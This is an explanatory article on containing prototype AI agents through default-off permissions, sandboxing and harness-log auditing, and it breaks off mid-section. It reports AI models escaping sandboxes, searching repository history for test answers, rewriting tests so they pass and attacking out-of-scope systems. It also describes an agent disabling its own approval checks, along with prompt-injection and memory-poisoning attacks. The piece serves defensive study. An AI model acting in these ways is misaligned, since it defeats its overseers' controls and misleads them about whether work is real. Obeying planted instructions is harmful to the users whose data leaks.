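# Containing AI agent prototypes: capabilities off by default and the auditing of harness logs

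## What is an agent harness, and what does it mean to freeze capabilities by default?

An AI agent is a language model joined to software, called the harness, that lets it act, for example by reading and writing files, running programs or calling other services. The model itself only produces text, and the harness turns that text into actions, so the harness is the natural place to limit what the agent can do. Freezing capabilities by default is one way to set those limits. Every action starts switched off, someone or something outside the agent switches on the few that the task needs, and nothing the agent does can switch on more. The harness also records each run in a harness log, which people can search afterwards for attempts to go beyond what the operator authorised.

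Most agents in use today start from the other end. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, took 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and looked for the counterpart of each in widely used agents. Only 11 had carried over intact and 65 were missing, most of them protections. By default, they found, whatever the model outputs runs with the full authority of the user whose machine it is on. (Ring 0 is a processor's most privileged level.)

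### One step of a run

For example, a prototype that repairs a code repository is allowed to read the repository, write to one folder and run the tests. It has no network access and no credentials (passwords or keys). When the operator asks it to fix a failing test, the harness passes the model that request and a description of the available tools.

The model responds with text in an agreed format that names a tool and gives its arguments, such as a request to read a certain file. This text has no effect outside the model until the harness acts on it. The harness parses the text, checks the proposed call against what the operator has permitted, and either carries it out or refuses it. It then adds the result, either the file's contents or a notice of refusal, to the model's input, and records the proposal, the decision and the result in the log. The model generates its next output from the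 updated input.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes almost the same job in its documentation. In the first turn the agent runs the tests and gets three failures, in the second it reads two files, and in the third it edits one of them and runs the tests again. The loop ends when the model produces an output with no tool call.

The loop continues after a refusal. The model receives the notice as text and may propose another way to achieve the same goal, so refusals are among the more interesting entries in a log.

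### The parts of a harness

People have used the word "harness" loosely. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, define it as the software layer that mediates between a model and its environment. The model's weights and training data fall outside it, and so does the thing the agent works on, here the repository. They divide the harness into eight components. To earn a place, a component has to recur across systems, correspond to a separate mechanism or point of failure, and plausibly make a difference to what the agent can do, its safety, its cost or how well others can audit it. For the code-repair prototype the eight might look like this:

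| Component | What it controls | In the code-repair prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration and planning | The order of steps, and when to stop | Run the tests, find the fault, edit, test again |
| Context and memory | What the model sees and what persists | The task, the files read so far, the test output |
| Tool and action interfaces | Which actions exist and how text becomes action | Read a file, write a file, run the tests |
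| Operational knowledge | Standing instructions | The project's coding conventions |
| Sandboxing | Boundaries on files, processes and networks | The repository, one writable folder, no network |
| Permission model | What runs automatically, needs approval or is off limits | The three permitted actions run; the harness refuses the rest |
| Verification, evaluation and observability | Checks on the output, and records | Test results and the harness log |
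| Execution runtime and lifecycle management | Checkpoints, retries, timeouts | A time limit on each test run |

Gertler and colleagues distinguish sandboxing from permissions because either can fail on its own. If the operator wants the prototype to add files to the writable folder and it deletes everything already there, the sandbox has held but the permissions have failed. If a process escapes the sandbox, no approval rule can contain it. Operational knowledge is separate from both. For example, an instruction to stay off the network is text that the model reads, and nothing enforces it.

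### Ability and capability

"Capability" has two meanings here. AI researchers mostly use the word for what a model is skilled enough to do. The older meaning comes from computer security. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines a capability as an unforgeable ticket proving that whoever presents it may access the object it names. Freezing applies to capabilities in the security sense, meaning things the system permits, and "ability" can then refer to the model's skill. For example, the model inside the code-repair prototype very likely has the ability to write a program that opens a network connection, even though the prototype has no capability to open one.

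What an agent can attempt and what it has access to can grow independently. In *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime for agents that extend themselves, an agent may load a new skill, which is a package of instructions and tools. The skill changes what the agent can attempt, but it doesn't give access to the files, shell or outside services that those tools would need. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* similarly distinguishes training and instructions, which shape what an agent tends to do, from the environment, which sets a hard limit on what it can reach.

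A model's measured ability depends on its harness. Gertler and colleagues cite a mobile-app programming benchmark on which the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. The benchmark has only 50 tasks, and the comparison did not control for how much computing power each harness used. Still, a low score in one harness is a poor reason to leave a permission on, because the same model may do better in another.

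### What freezing means exactly

Let *G* be the set of grants in force. Each grant names an action, a resource and limits on the arguments. The prototype's *G* has three members:

- (read, the repository, any file in it)
- (write, the output folder, any file inside it)
- (run, the project's test command, no extra options)

A call runs only if some grant in *G* covers it, meaning the action matches, the target lies within the named resource and the arguments are within the limits. The harness refuses all other calls. It doesn't need a separate rule to block network access, because no grant allows it.

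The definition also limits how *G* can change. *G* is empty before the operator does anything. A step by the agent may leave the set unchanged or shrink it, so *G*ₜ₊₁ ⊆ *G*ₜ, where *G*ₜ is the set after *t* steps of a run. Only a party outside the agent may add to it.

Several recent designs include parts of this. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) models a monitor whose state is the set of tools an agent may use. Trusted input can add tools to the set, and reading untrusted material removes certain ones. A set of tools is a coarse *G*, because permission to "write a file" doesn't specify which file. *AgentBound* (2025) adds that detail for tool servers. A general permission to read or write takes effect only once someone has tied it to a specific directory and access mode, and a network permission needs an exact address.

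"The agent" has to include any helpers it starts, or it could use a helper to gain capabilities it lacks itself. In *L3M* (2026), an agent may issue grants to the agents it creates but never to itself, and a new agent's grants never exceed its parent's. *AgentKernel* (2026) enforces a similar rule with cryptographic signatures, so that a careless policy at one stage cannot grant more than the previous stage signed for.

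The definition combines two properties, and a harness can have one without the other. "Off until granted" describes the start of a run, and "fixed during the run" describes what the agent can change after that. A harness that starts with an empty *G* but keeps its permission settings in a file the agent can write to has only the first property, because the agent can grant itself capabilities. Gertler and colleagues sketch how such a system might decay: an agent edits a test so that it accepts incomplete output, then gives a new tool write access, then disables the approval that governed the tool. None of these steps has to look like a loss of control on its own. A harness has only the second property if its agent holds all of the user's authority from the start and cannot alter its permissions.

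Some vendors go further and let nobody widen the limits during a run. XBOW, which sells agents for security testing, says its own product locks the set of permitted targets at launch and gives the agent no way to expand it.

One reasonable objection to freezing capabilities is that tasks change as an agent works on them. The repair may turn out to need a library that nobody foresaw. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) warn in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* that static, hand-written access policies quickly become inadequate when plans evolve. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) describes a static permission model as insufficient and recommends permissions with explicit scopes, bounds on parameters and time limits. Freezing as defined here allows for such changes because the operator can add a grant at any moment, but the agent has to stop and wait for it.

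*AgentBetta* (2026) is designed to avoid the wait. Its controller infers which operations would help and widens the agent's permissions during the run, but only within an eligible set defined by an outside policy. The eligible set is the real *G*, because anything in it can become available without another outside decision. An operator who wants to know the worst case can find it by checking that set rather than the current permissions.

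*G* can also be wrong from the start. *Agenra* (2026) describes a monitor meant to block forbidden calls even when an agent proposes them deliberately, but reports that the monitor cannot enforce a rule missing from the policy. If the operator intended the prototype to have no credentials but a developer once left a password in the repository, permission to read "any file" also covers the password. The harness then allows more than the task's scope, meaning the actions and targets the operator authorised.

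### The security research behind the idea

The principles are about fifty years old and date from when many people shared one large computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the US Air Force on machines whose users held different security clearances. Until then the main defence had been to keep outsiders off the system, but Anderson's panel assumed a malicious user who already had legitimate access and could run his own programs. The remedy was to allow a program only those references "authorized (by an external authority)". This is the condition that only an outside party may add to *G*.

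Anderson called the component that does this a reference monitor. The mechanism that implements it must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely. Anderson's report represents the permissions as a matrix, with rows for users and programs and columns for files and devices. *G* is one row of that matrix with limits on arguments added. The report also describes a Honeywell system that did not meet the requirements. Its hardware check on memory access stopped applying whenever the supervisor program acted for a user, and the supervisor, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, was far too large to verify.

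Present-day agents do poorly on the same test. Li and colleagues conclude that rules written into a prompt meet none of the three requirements. In experiments on three command-line coding agents, they also found that access checks were inside individual tools, so a write refused by one tool could still go through another. Such checks don't meet the requirement that a monitor always be invoked.

A year after Anderson's report, Lampson (1973) addressed a different problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*: how to run a borrowed program on private data without letting it pass the data on. He observed that confinement is a constraint someone imposes on a program while it runs, not a property of the program. An operator can therefore confine an agent without first determining what the model is inclined to do. Lampson noted that data can still leave through stored files, through channels with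 a legitimate purpose, such as the bill for the service, and through covert channels, such as the load a program puts on the machine. Total isolation would prevent this, but he thought it quite impractical. The code-repair prototype has no network access, but it returns a patch, which is a legitimate channel, and somebody will read the patch and probably run it.

The field takes its vocabulary from eight design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder published in 1975. The one closest to freezing is fail-safe defaults, which means that a system refuses access unless there is permission for it. They argued that when a designer makes a mistake, a system that lists what is allowed tends to refuse something legitimate, which people notice quickly, while a system that lists what is forbidden tends to allow something it should refuse, which nobody may ever notice in normal use. Least privilege means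 that each program has only the privileges its job requires, which limits the damage from an error and leaves fewer programs to audit when something goes wrong. Complete mediation means checking every access and distrusting the remembered result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since.

Saltzer and Schroeder also saw that checking the starting permissions is not enough, because permissions can change. They wrote that to learn whether a user could read a file, one should check whether he has access, then whether he can change who has access, then whether he can change who may change that, and so on. Requiring capabilities to be "fixed during the run" is an attempt to end that regress at the first step. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings and did not claim that following them makes a system secure. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic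 AI* (2026), a survey, argues that the concerns behind such principles also apply to agents, and are more serious for them, because agents make decisions autonomously over many steps and mix trusted with untrusted material.

### Three sources of harm, and the case of prototypes

Anthropic groups the security risks of agents by source. A user may misuse the agent, out of malice or carelessness. The model may misbehave by taking a harmful action that no one asked for. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task, and search a repository's history for the answers to a coding test. An outsider may also attack the agent, often by prompt injection, which is text planted in a file or web page that makes the model follow someone else's instructions.

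All of these can happen to the code-repair prototype. Its user might ask it to disable a security test that keeps failing. The model might rewrite a test so that it passes instead of fixing the code. A comment in a third-party file might contain an instruction to send the source code to a stranger. *G* blocks a direct attempt to send the code, since no grant covers the network. It blocks the other two only if the tests are outside the writable folder.

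The categories can overlap in practice. In a February 2026 exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude a prompt with a hidden purpose, and Claude sent out credentials in 24 of 25 tries. The attacker's instructions came through a legitimate user, so defences that rely on the user's intent could not detect the attack. Limiting what the agent can access works regardless of who is to blame, because the agent cannot send out credentials that were never in its sandbox.

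One reason to treat prototypes separately is that nobody yet knows what they can do, and finding out is often the purpose of the test. According to Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026), OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026 after internal testing pointed to "critical" cyber abilities. Axios also reports that in 2019 a founder of the security company Horizon3.ai ran a prototype agent on his home network, and a misconfigured firewall let it get beyond that network and start scanning other systems.

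Developers also tend to test prototypes with fewer safeguards than they use for products. Gertler and colleagues note that the safeguards of OpenAI's deployed products were absent during its internal cybersecurity evaluations of July 2026, in which models compromised systems outside their task. OpenAI later reported preliminary experiments in which the tendency to attack out-of-scope systems could fall more than 100-fold under a production harness and system prompt. That figure comes from the developer and from a single evaluation, so it is weak evidence about other settings. Still, it suggests that a prototype can be under its weakest controls when its developers know least about it. For the code-repair agent, it is safer to derive *G* from what the repair requires than from beliefs about what the model can or cannot do.

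## How does a harness keep tools switched off until they are granted?

The harness compares every proposed call with its list of grants before anything runs. With actual tool names filled in, the code-repair prototype's three grants (the set *G*) look like this:

| Tool | Resource | Limits on the arguments |
|---|---|---|
| `read_file` | The repository | The path must lead to a file inside the repository |
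| `write_file` | The output folder | The path must lead to a file inside the output folder |
| `run_tests` | The project's test command | No extra options |

*The Containment Gap* (Hossain, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that closely matches this table. It refuses the call if the agent has already made too many. Otherwise it looks for the tool's name on the list, works out where the path really leads, and compares that location with the folders the agent may read or write. It needs the real location because a path can begin inside a permitted folder and lead out of it. The check is ordinary code with no language model in it, and each refusal includes the name of the rule that caused it.

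Suppose the operator asks the prototype to fix a failing test for a function that handles dates. The model proposes calling `read_file` on `dates.py`. The tool is in the table and the path leads to a file in the repository, so the harness reads the file and passes its contents to the model.

The model then proposes a call to `fetch_url` to look up a library's documentation. It was not offered this tool, but a tool call is only text, so the model can write any name. The harness doesn't find the name in the table and refuses the call without checking the address.

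Next the model proposes a `write_file` call that would change the expected date in the failing test so that the test passes. `write_file` is in the table, but the tests are outside the output folder, so the harness refuses again. A harness that checked only the tool's name would have allowed the call.

### Offering a tool and authorising a call

Many agents run on harnesses that check only the tool's name. Developers usually build agents from a framework, which is a library of ready-made harness parts. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited published versions of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payments company. All of them let a developer choose which tools the model sees, but by default none checks whether a call with particular values is allowed. They may check the form of the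 arguments, so that a refund tool rejects a word where it expects a number, but an attacker's account number would pass this check because it has the same form as a customer's.

This makes the agent what security researchers call a confused deputy, a program that outsiders can trick into misusing its authority. For example, an agent that handles refunds holds the company's payment key. A stranger who emails the company doesn't have the key, but if the email gets the model to propose a refund to a certain account, the harness uses the key to pay it. The code-repair prototype could have a milder version of this weakness, because the process that runs its tools may well be able to write anywhere on the disk, and the model supplies the path.

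Mellafe Zuvic tested LangChain on a mock shop by giving it a ready-made call that changed the shop's payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain carried it out. SCOPEGATE, a checking program Mellafe Zuvic wrote, refused the identical call because the account was not on the shop's list of verified accounts. The test shows how the framework handles a bad call, but because the call was supplied, it does not measure how often models make such calls. For that, Mellafe Zuvic cites a companion benchmark of 27 models, in which the 12 cheaper models attempted an unauthorised call in about 60% of trials on average, and the 15 flagship models in about 19%.

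SCOPEGATE sits between the model and the tools, and goes through these steps in order:

1. It looks for the tool in the policy and refuses the call if the tool isn't there.
2. It compares each restricted argument, such as an account or a web address, with a list of allowed values.
3. For payments and refunds, it checks that the amount is a real number between zero and a ceiling.
4. For actions with side effects, it can require a key that stops the same action from running twice.
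5. It refuses anything that hasn't passed all of these, including any call that makes the checker itself fail.

The code-repair prototype makes no payments, so it mainly needs the list of tools, the limits on arguments and the default refusal.

The policy has to come from the operator. Mellafe Zuvic rules out any part of it derived from a model's output, even output produced before the run began. Otherwise, text that can corrupt a call could also corrupt the rule for judging that call.

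To test SCOPEGATE, Mellafe Zuvic wrote 48 calls meant to bypass it, using altered tool names, invisible characters and values of the wrong type. SCOPEGATE blocked them all, although the same tests had exposed a flaw in an earlier version. A language model then acted as the attacker for 40 rounds and was given the reason for each refusal. It made 29 unauthorised attempts, and SCOPEGATE refused all of them. Of the other 11 attempts, nine were malformed and two were legitimate. In a simulated payment agent, the model tried to make an unauthorised payout in all 10 trials, and SCOPEGATE refused each one. It also allowed all 10 legitimate calls in a control test.

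Mellafe Zuvic cautions that these zeros hold for the calls in the test set, for that attacker and for 40 rounds, and don't prove that nobody can get past the program. Longer attacks and timing attacks remain untested. The ten legitimate calls are probably the weakest evidence. Even if they were a random sample, zero wrong refusals in ten would be compatible with a true rate of about one in four. SCOPEGATE also has no effect on what the model tells a user in plain text.

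Tests can only sample what a model might output. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) instead assume the model may produce any action, and require the harness to enforce its policy on all of them. The paper includes a machine-checked proof that a harness can do this for rules about the actions, arguments and states in the paper's formal description of the system. The proof doesn't cover effects missing from that description.

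A check can also cover the wrong argument. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) studies a coding agent that has to upload a status report to an approved service, while planted instructions tell it to send a secret to the same service. When the harness checked only the destination, both the report and the secret arrived. After a check on the contents was added, two attacks in a larger set of tasks still got the secret out, because the check recognised only one form of it. In a small follow-up, an exact rule for what the report had to contain stopped both attacks but also refused two legitimate reports with slightly different formatting. A version that ignored such differences accepted both reports and still stopped the attacks. These last two experiments had 12 and 4 runs, all with a single model, so they illustrate the trade-off but don't measure it. The prototype's write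 grant has a similar gap, since it limits where the agent writes but not what it writes.

A harness also has to act on what its checks find. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) covers five frameworks in which one component flagged suspected injections and another only logged the flag. When a flag stopped the run instead, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 48.3% to 10.8%.

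### What deployed frameworks provide

Hossain and colleagues asked a broader question than Mellafe Zuvic: which protections do frameworks switch on without any effort by the developer? They rated LangChain, AutoGPT and OpenAI's Agents SDK on six:

- a policy check between the model's plan and its execution
- limits on the tools and arguments available in a session
- validation of anything the agent writes to memory
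- checks wherever data passes from one stage to the next
- signed messages between agents
- automatic monitoring of runs

None of the 18 ratings was "on by default". Ten protections were available if the developer configured them, and eight were absent. AutoGPT, which Hossain and colleagues describe as the most autonomous of the three frameworks, lacked five of the six protections, and OpenAI's kit lacked one. All three lacked memory validation, though that rating means less for OpenAI's kit, which has no memory of its own to validate. The ratings record whether a mechanism exists, not how well it works, and frameworks change quickly.

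They then tested their own check on a LangChain agent, using 100 prompts that led to forbidden tool calls. Half were attempts to read files outside the permitted folder, and the rest were attempts to contact outside services or write to protected files. All 100 attempts succeeded without the check, and none succeeded with it.

This result isn't surprising, because a list of permitted folders ought to stop calls to other folders. The more useful finding is that the check requires no changes to the framework itself and adds about 0.13 milliseconds per call, which is too little to justify leaving it out.

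### Six patterns that take more away

Per-call checks leave an agent free to use its permitted tools in any order, and for reasons it picked up from anything it read. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, propose six patterns that restrict agents further. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. Each pattern takes something away from the agent, and most leave an attacker with some influence:

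| Pattern | What the agent loses | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | Sight of the results of its actions; it only picks from a fixed menu | Nothing by way of tool results, which the model never sees |
| Plan-then-execute | The freedom to change its list of actions once it starts reading | Change the contents of a planned action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | Tools, for the models that read documents; each returns only a tightly limited answer, such as yes or no | Distort the answer about its own document |
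| Dual LLM | Sight of untrusted text, for the model with tools; tools, for the model that reads the text | Distort what the reading model hands back |
| Code-then-execute | The freedom to depart from a program it wrote before reading anything | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The user's request, once the agent has turned it into a query | Shape the query itself |

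These patterns don't replace the permission table. For example, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a desktop assistant that commits in advance to two harmless-looking commands, one to find files and one to move them. Planted text could still get it to find sensitive files and copy them to a public network drive, because the plan fixed the commands but not their arguments.

The patterns also suit some tasks much better than others. An action-selector couldn't repair code, because the agent has to see the test output. A fixed list of actions would be awkward too, since the test results determine which file needs editing. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list the dual LLM pattern for software engineering agents.

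### CaMeL step by step

The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It combines the dual LLM and code-then-execute patterns. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, and Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, both describe how it works. Applied to the code-repair prototype, the steps would be roughly these:

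1. A planning model receives the operator's request and the descriptions of the tools, and nothing else. It writes a complete program in a restricted form of Python: run the tests, find out which file is at fault, read that file, get a corrected version, and write it to the output folder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the test output and the file's contents in variables that the planning model never sees.
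3. Where the program needs a model to interpret untrusted text, for example to pick the faulty file's name out of the test output, it calls a separate reading model that has no tools.
4. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may see it, and the labels carry over to anything computed from that value. (CaMeL's designers call these labels "capabilities", which is yet another use of the word.)
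5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels on the arguments against a policy for that tool. For example, a policy might block an email containing private data if the recipient has no right to read it.

Suppose the faulty file contains a comment with an instruction to send the source code to a stranger. The program has no step that sends anything, and nothing the reading model returns can add one. This is a stronger guarantee than training a model to ignore such comments, because it doesn't depend on how the model reacts.

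The comment can still influence which of the program's existing branches runs, which Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. In their example, an agent whose plan includes dealing with cookie notices clicks on a malicious advertisement that looks like one. The comment can also influence the corrected file, since the reading model produced that file after reading the comment. This matters more for code repair than for most tasks, because the corrected file is the whole product. A strict policy could refuse to write anything that derives from untrusted text, but then the prototype couldn't deliver a repair.

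Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, add that CaMeL trusts the user's own request and doesn't inspect the agent's final answer. Each tool also needs its own policy, and these policies become hard to maintain in an organisation with hundreds of tools.

#### What CaMeL costs

The usual test is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in areas such as email, banking and travel, and 35 attacker goals. According to Singh and Srinivasa, who quote the original result, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Tallam and Miller give 67% for CaMeL on the same benchmark, and neither account explains the difference.

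Later results are mostly less favourable. In an adapted run for *SecureClaw* (2026), none of the 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. *AgentSys* (2026) also found a severe loss of usefulness with GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which one agent delegates work to four specialists. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

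The model seems to account for much of this variation. A CaMeL planner has to write a program that handles data it has never seen, and weaker models are worse at that. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of every tool's output format to get reasonable results. The task also matters. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, where the planner has to anticipate every pop-up and failed click. Their version kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models.

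CaMeL is also expensive to run. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) puts its token use at about 2.8 times the undefended agent's for the median AgentDojo task. (Tokens are the units of text that model providers charge for.)

The benefit is that attacks rarely succeed, even with weak models. Across 15 small models, *CapLite* (2026) reports 20 successes in 13,935 attacks on CaMeL.

### How an agent can gain powers during a run

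These checks all assume that the agent can neither change *G* nor get around it. Progent, which also checks each call, enforces the first condition mechanically. Singh and Srinivasa describe how a solver examines each policy update, and how an update can only shrink the set of possible actions unless it is approved. In practice, though, agents gain new powers in several ways, and each has to be handled separately.

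#### Skills

Some agents save scripts or instructions they have written and load these skills later. A saved skill is harmless to *G* as long as the harness sends every call the skill makes through the same table, as in Agent libOS, where loading a skill gives no new access. If the skill tries to register itself as a new tool, the harness won't find its name in the table.

A harness that loads an agent's skills as trusted extensions of itself is dangerous because it lets the agent write part of its own harness. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends keeping enforcement credentials and audit records where the agent cannot write. When a skill or memory looks suspicious, a harness can freeze it, stop the agent from retrieving it, or pause outside calls. The survey also notes that removing the suspicious item may not be enough, because other stored items may derive from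 it. The simplest rule for the code-repair prototype is that the harness never loads anything from the output folder.

#### Memory

Stored memory can change what an agent does without changing *G*. Hossain and colleagues built a simulated agent that approves or denies welfare claims by income and household size. After ten of 40 claims, they wrote a false policy note into its memory, telling it to deny low-income applicants from one region. The agent then wrongly denied every eligible applicant from that region. Accuracy fell from 91% to 56% with a small local model, and the attack worked just as reliably on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o. A permission table would not have prevented this, because the agent already had permission to deny claims. *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (Lazer, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) also treats memory poisoning as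 a different risk from unauthorised access.

As a remedy, Hossain and colleagues tested a validator that checks each note before it enters memory. It looks at the note's source and format, and searches for phrases that override policy or single out a group. With the validator on, no decisions flipped in the original experiment, but under a more complicated eligibility rule, 17% of the targeted decisions still flipped with GPT-4o-mini. The validator relies on fixed text patterns for known kinds of attack, and Hossain and colleagues concede that a differently worded note might get past it. A stricter option is to make memory read-only during a run and hold new notes for someone to review. The code-repair prototype can do without lasting memory, since each repair starts from the repository.

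#### Tool servers

A tool server is a separate program that offers tools to any agent that connects to it. An agent can find new tools by connecting to a new server, or when a server adds tools during a run. SCOPEGATE refuses these tools because the policy doesn't list them. Mellafe Zuvic also requires the policy to stay unchanged for the whole conversation, and not to load from any address the model can influence. If a server changes what a tool does but keeps its name, a list of names can't detect the change, so the operator should also keep the server at a fixed version.

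#### Sub-agents

Designs such as L3M and AgentKernel stop a helper from receiving more grants than the agent that started it has. This limit is necessary, but Peters-Gill and colleagues show that it isn't enough. They built a system with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, each protected by CaMeL. A user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. Text planted in the database contained an instruction to send the same data to an outside email address.

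The database agent and the orchestrator both kept to their plans, but the orchestrator put the summary, including the planted text, into its instruction to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole instruction as a trusted request from its user, and its planner added a step that sent the email. Every agent used only tools it had permission to use, but untrusted data became a trusted instruction when it passed from one agent to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this failure boundary laundering. They also prove that, under a mild assumption about what users can ask for, any such system with more than one agent and at least one untrusted tool has this weakness, even if every agent is secure on its own.

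Their fix gives each helper two channels, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, so agents must send anything they have read through the data channel, which the helper's planner cannot see. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo with five models and 949 attacked tasks per model. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and none with the two channels. On AssetOpsBench, the change lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points.

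### The cost in usefulness

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) notes that overly restrictive defences can hurt an agent's performance on complex tasks with many steps. Singh and Srinivasa tested a strict sandbox that prevented all the attack harm they measured. But it also blocked legitimate uploads, so the agent completed its ordinary tasks in only 6 of 8 runs in one set and 12 of 24 in the other.

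Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reply that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees as long as they rely on current language models, so the practical question is which narrower agents can still do useful work. They also argue that restrictions often reduce an agent's usefulness only slightly if they fit the task. An email assistant, for example, rarely needs to choose its actions based on an email's contents, so fixing its plan in advance barely limits it.

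The measurements suggest that agents complete many more tasks under narrow grants than under CaMeL's separation of planning from reading. In Progent's own evaluation, as Singh and Srinivasa report it, checking each call against a policy cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the share of tasks completed fell only from 79.4% to 76.3%. In the *SecureClaw* comparison, Progent completed 59 of the 97 ordinary tasks and CaMeL completed 29, but at least 20 attacks got past Progent and none got past CaMeL.

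Progent, however, has a language model write the policy from the user's request, as *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) describes. Mellafe Zuvic's rule forbids this. *CapLite* offers some support for forbidding it, because in its tests on small models, defences that let the model write its own security rules completed more tasks but also let more attacks through.

Another version of the objection is that better models will make the restrictions unnecessary. In the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, no attack on GPT-5.5 succeeded even without CaMeL. They warn against concluding much from this, because the benchmark's attacks are fixed in advance, and in large-scale tests, attackers who adapt have succeeded against every frontier model tested. An agent can also overstep when nobody is attacking it, as when the date-fixing model tried to rewrite its own test.

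## What can an agent still reach once it may run code?

The harness could refuse that rewrite because the model proposed it as a `write_file` call, and the harness checks every call. It has no such control over a running program. The code-repair prototype is allowed to run the project's tests, and to show whether a repair works, the tests have to run the code the model wrote. If that code overwrites a test file or opens a network connection, it does so without a tool call, so the harness has no call to check against its table.

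The grant to run the test command is therefore much wider than it looks. It fixes the command, but by default the resulting process can do whatever the user who started it can do. Leaving `fetch_url` out of the table then does little to stop the agent from fetching URLs.

Lists of permitted commands have the same weakness. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about agent security, describes an attack on Snowflake's Cortex agent, which could run certain commands without approval because its developers considered them safe. Text planted in a code repository got the agent to use one of those commands to run an attacker's program. Snowflake has since fixed the flaw, but Willison distrusts all such lists. He prefers to assume that any command an agent runs can do whatever its process is allowed to do, so the limits have to apply to the process.

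The operating system can set limits of this kind. To open a file or a network connection, a program has to make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel handles these calls for every process, so a limit set there also applies to code the model has just written. A virtual machine (VM) goes further. It is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and programs inside it can use only the disks and connections that the software outside provides.

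*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends giving each component that runs code a restricted view of the files, bounded network access, controlled environment variables (settings a program inherits when it starts) and no credentials unless someone explicitly grants them. Existing systems differ in how much they sandbox. NemoClaw sandboxes the whole agent, while IronClaw sandboxes only the individual tools it calls directly, not those it reaches through a separate tool server.

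### Files, processes, network and credentials

The simplest way to protect a file is to leave it out of the sandbox. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* advises developers to include only the directories an agent needs, and to make them read-only where possible. For the code-repair prototype, the repository would be read-only and the output folder writable. The kernel would then block any attempt by the repaired code to overwrite a test. Alternatively, an overlay lets the agent appear to edit the repository while the changes go into a separate layer, which someone can inspect and then apply or discard.

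Making a directory read-only prevents changes, but it doesn't stop an agent from reading the files. Anthropic lists ten kinds of file that often contain passwords or keys, and suggests copying only the source files into the sandbox. That would also keep out most forgotten credentials in the prototype's repository, but not a password typed into the source code.

Processes are harder to separate, because they share a machine. The usual tool is a container, a group of processes with its own view of the files, the network and the other processes. Containers share the host machine's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel could let a program escape. gVisor, a substitute kernel written by Google, handles most system calls itself, and an attacker would have to break it before getting even limited access to the host's kernel. To escape from a VM, an attacker has to find a flaw in the hypervisor, the software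 that runs the VM, or in the devices it simulates.

Stronger separation usually makes programs slower. According to Anthropic, gVisor adds almost nothing to pure computation but makes simple system calls about twice as slow. Work that constantly opens and closes files can be 10 to 200 times slower, which could matter for a large test suite. VMs generally have high overhead, although Firecracker, a stripped-down VM, starts in under 125 milliseconds. A sandbox also needs limits on memory and the number of processes, since a runaway test could otherwise crash the host without escaping the sandbox.

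The code-repair prototype needs no network, so its sandbox can have no outside connection. Agents that do need one usually get a proxy, a program that forwards requests to the addresses on an allowlist and refuses the rest. The proxy is only useful if traffic has to go through it. Some developers rely on an environment variable to direct programs to the proxy, but some programs ignore it and connect directly. With Anthropic's sandbox software, such direct connections fail.

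By default, Anthropic's proxy relies on the address the program gives and doesn't decrypt the traffic, so code in the sandbox may be able to reach a destination that isn't on the allowlist. A proxy that decrypts and inspects each request can close this gap, but it takes more work to set up.

Credentials are safest outside the sandbox. A proxy can add the key to a request after it leaves the sandbox, so the agent never sees the key. Willison describes this in Deno Sandbox, a hosted service where programs receive only a placeholder, which a proxy replaces with the real secret for approved addresses. This prevents the agent from leaking the key, but the agent can still misuse it during the run, because the proxy will also add the key to harmful requests unless it checks what each request does.

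### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic combines these boundaries differently in three products, and in May 2026 it described the designs and their failures:

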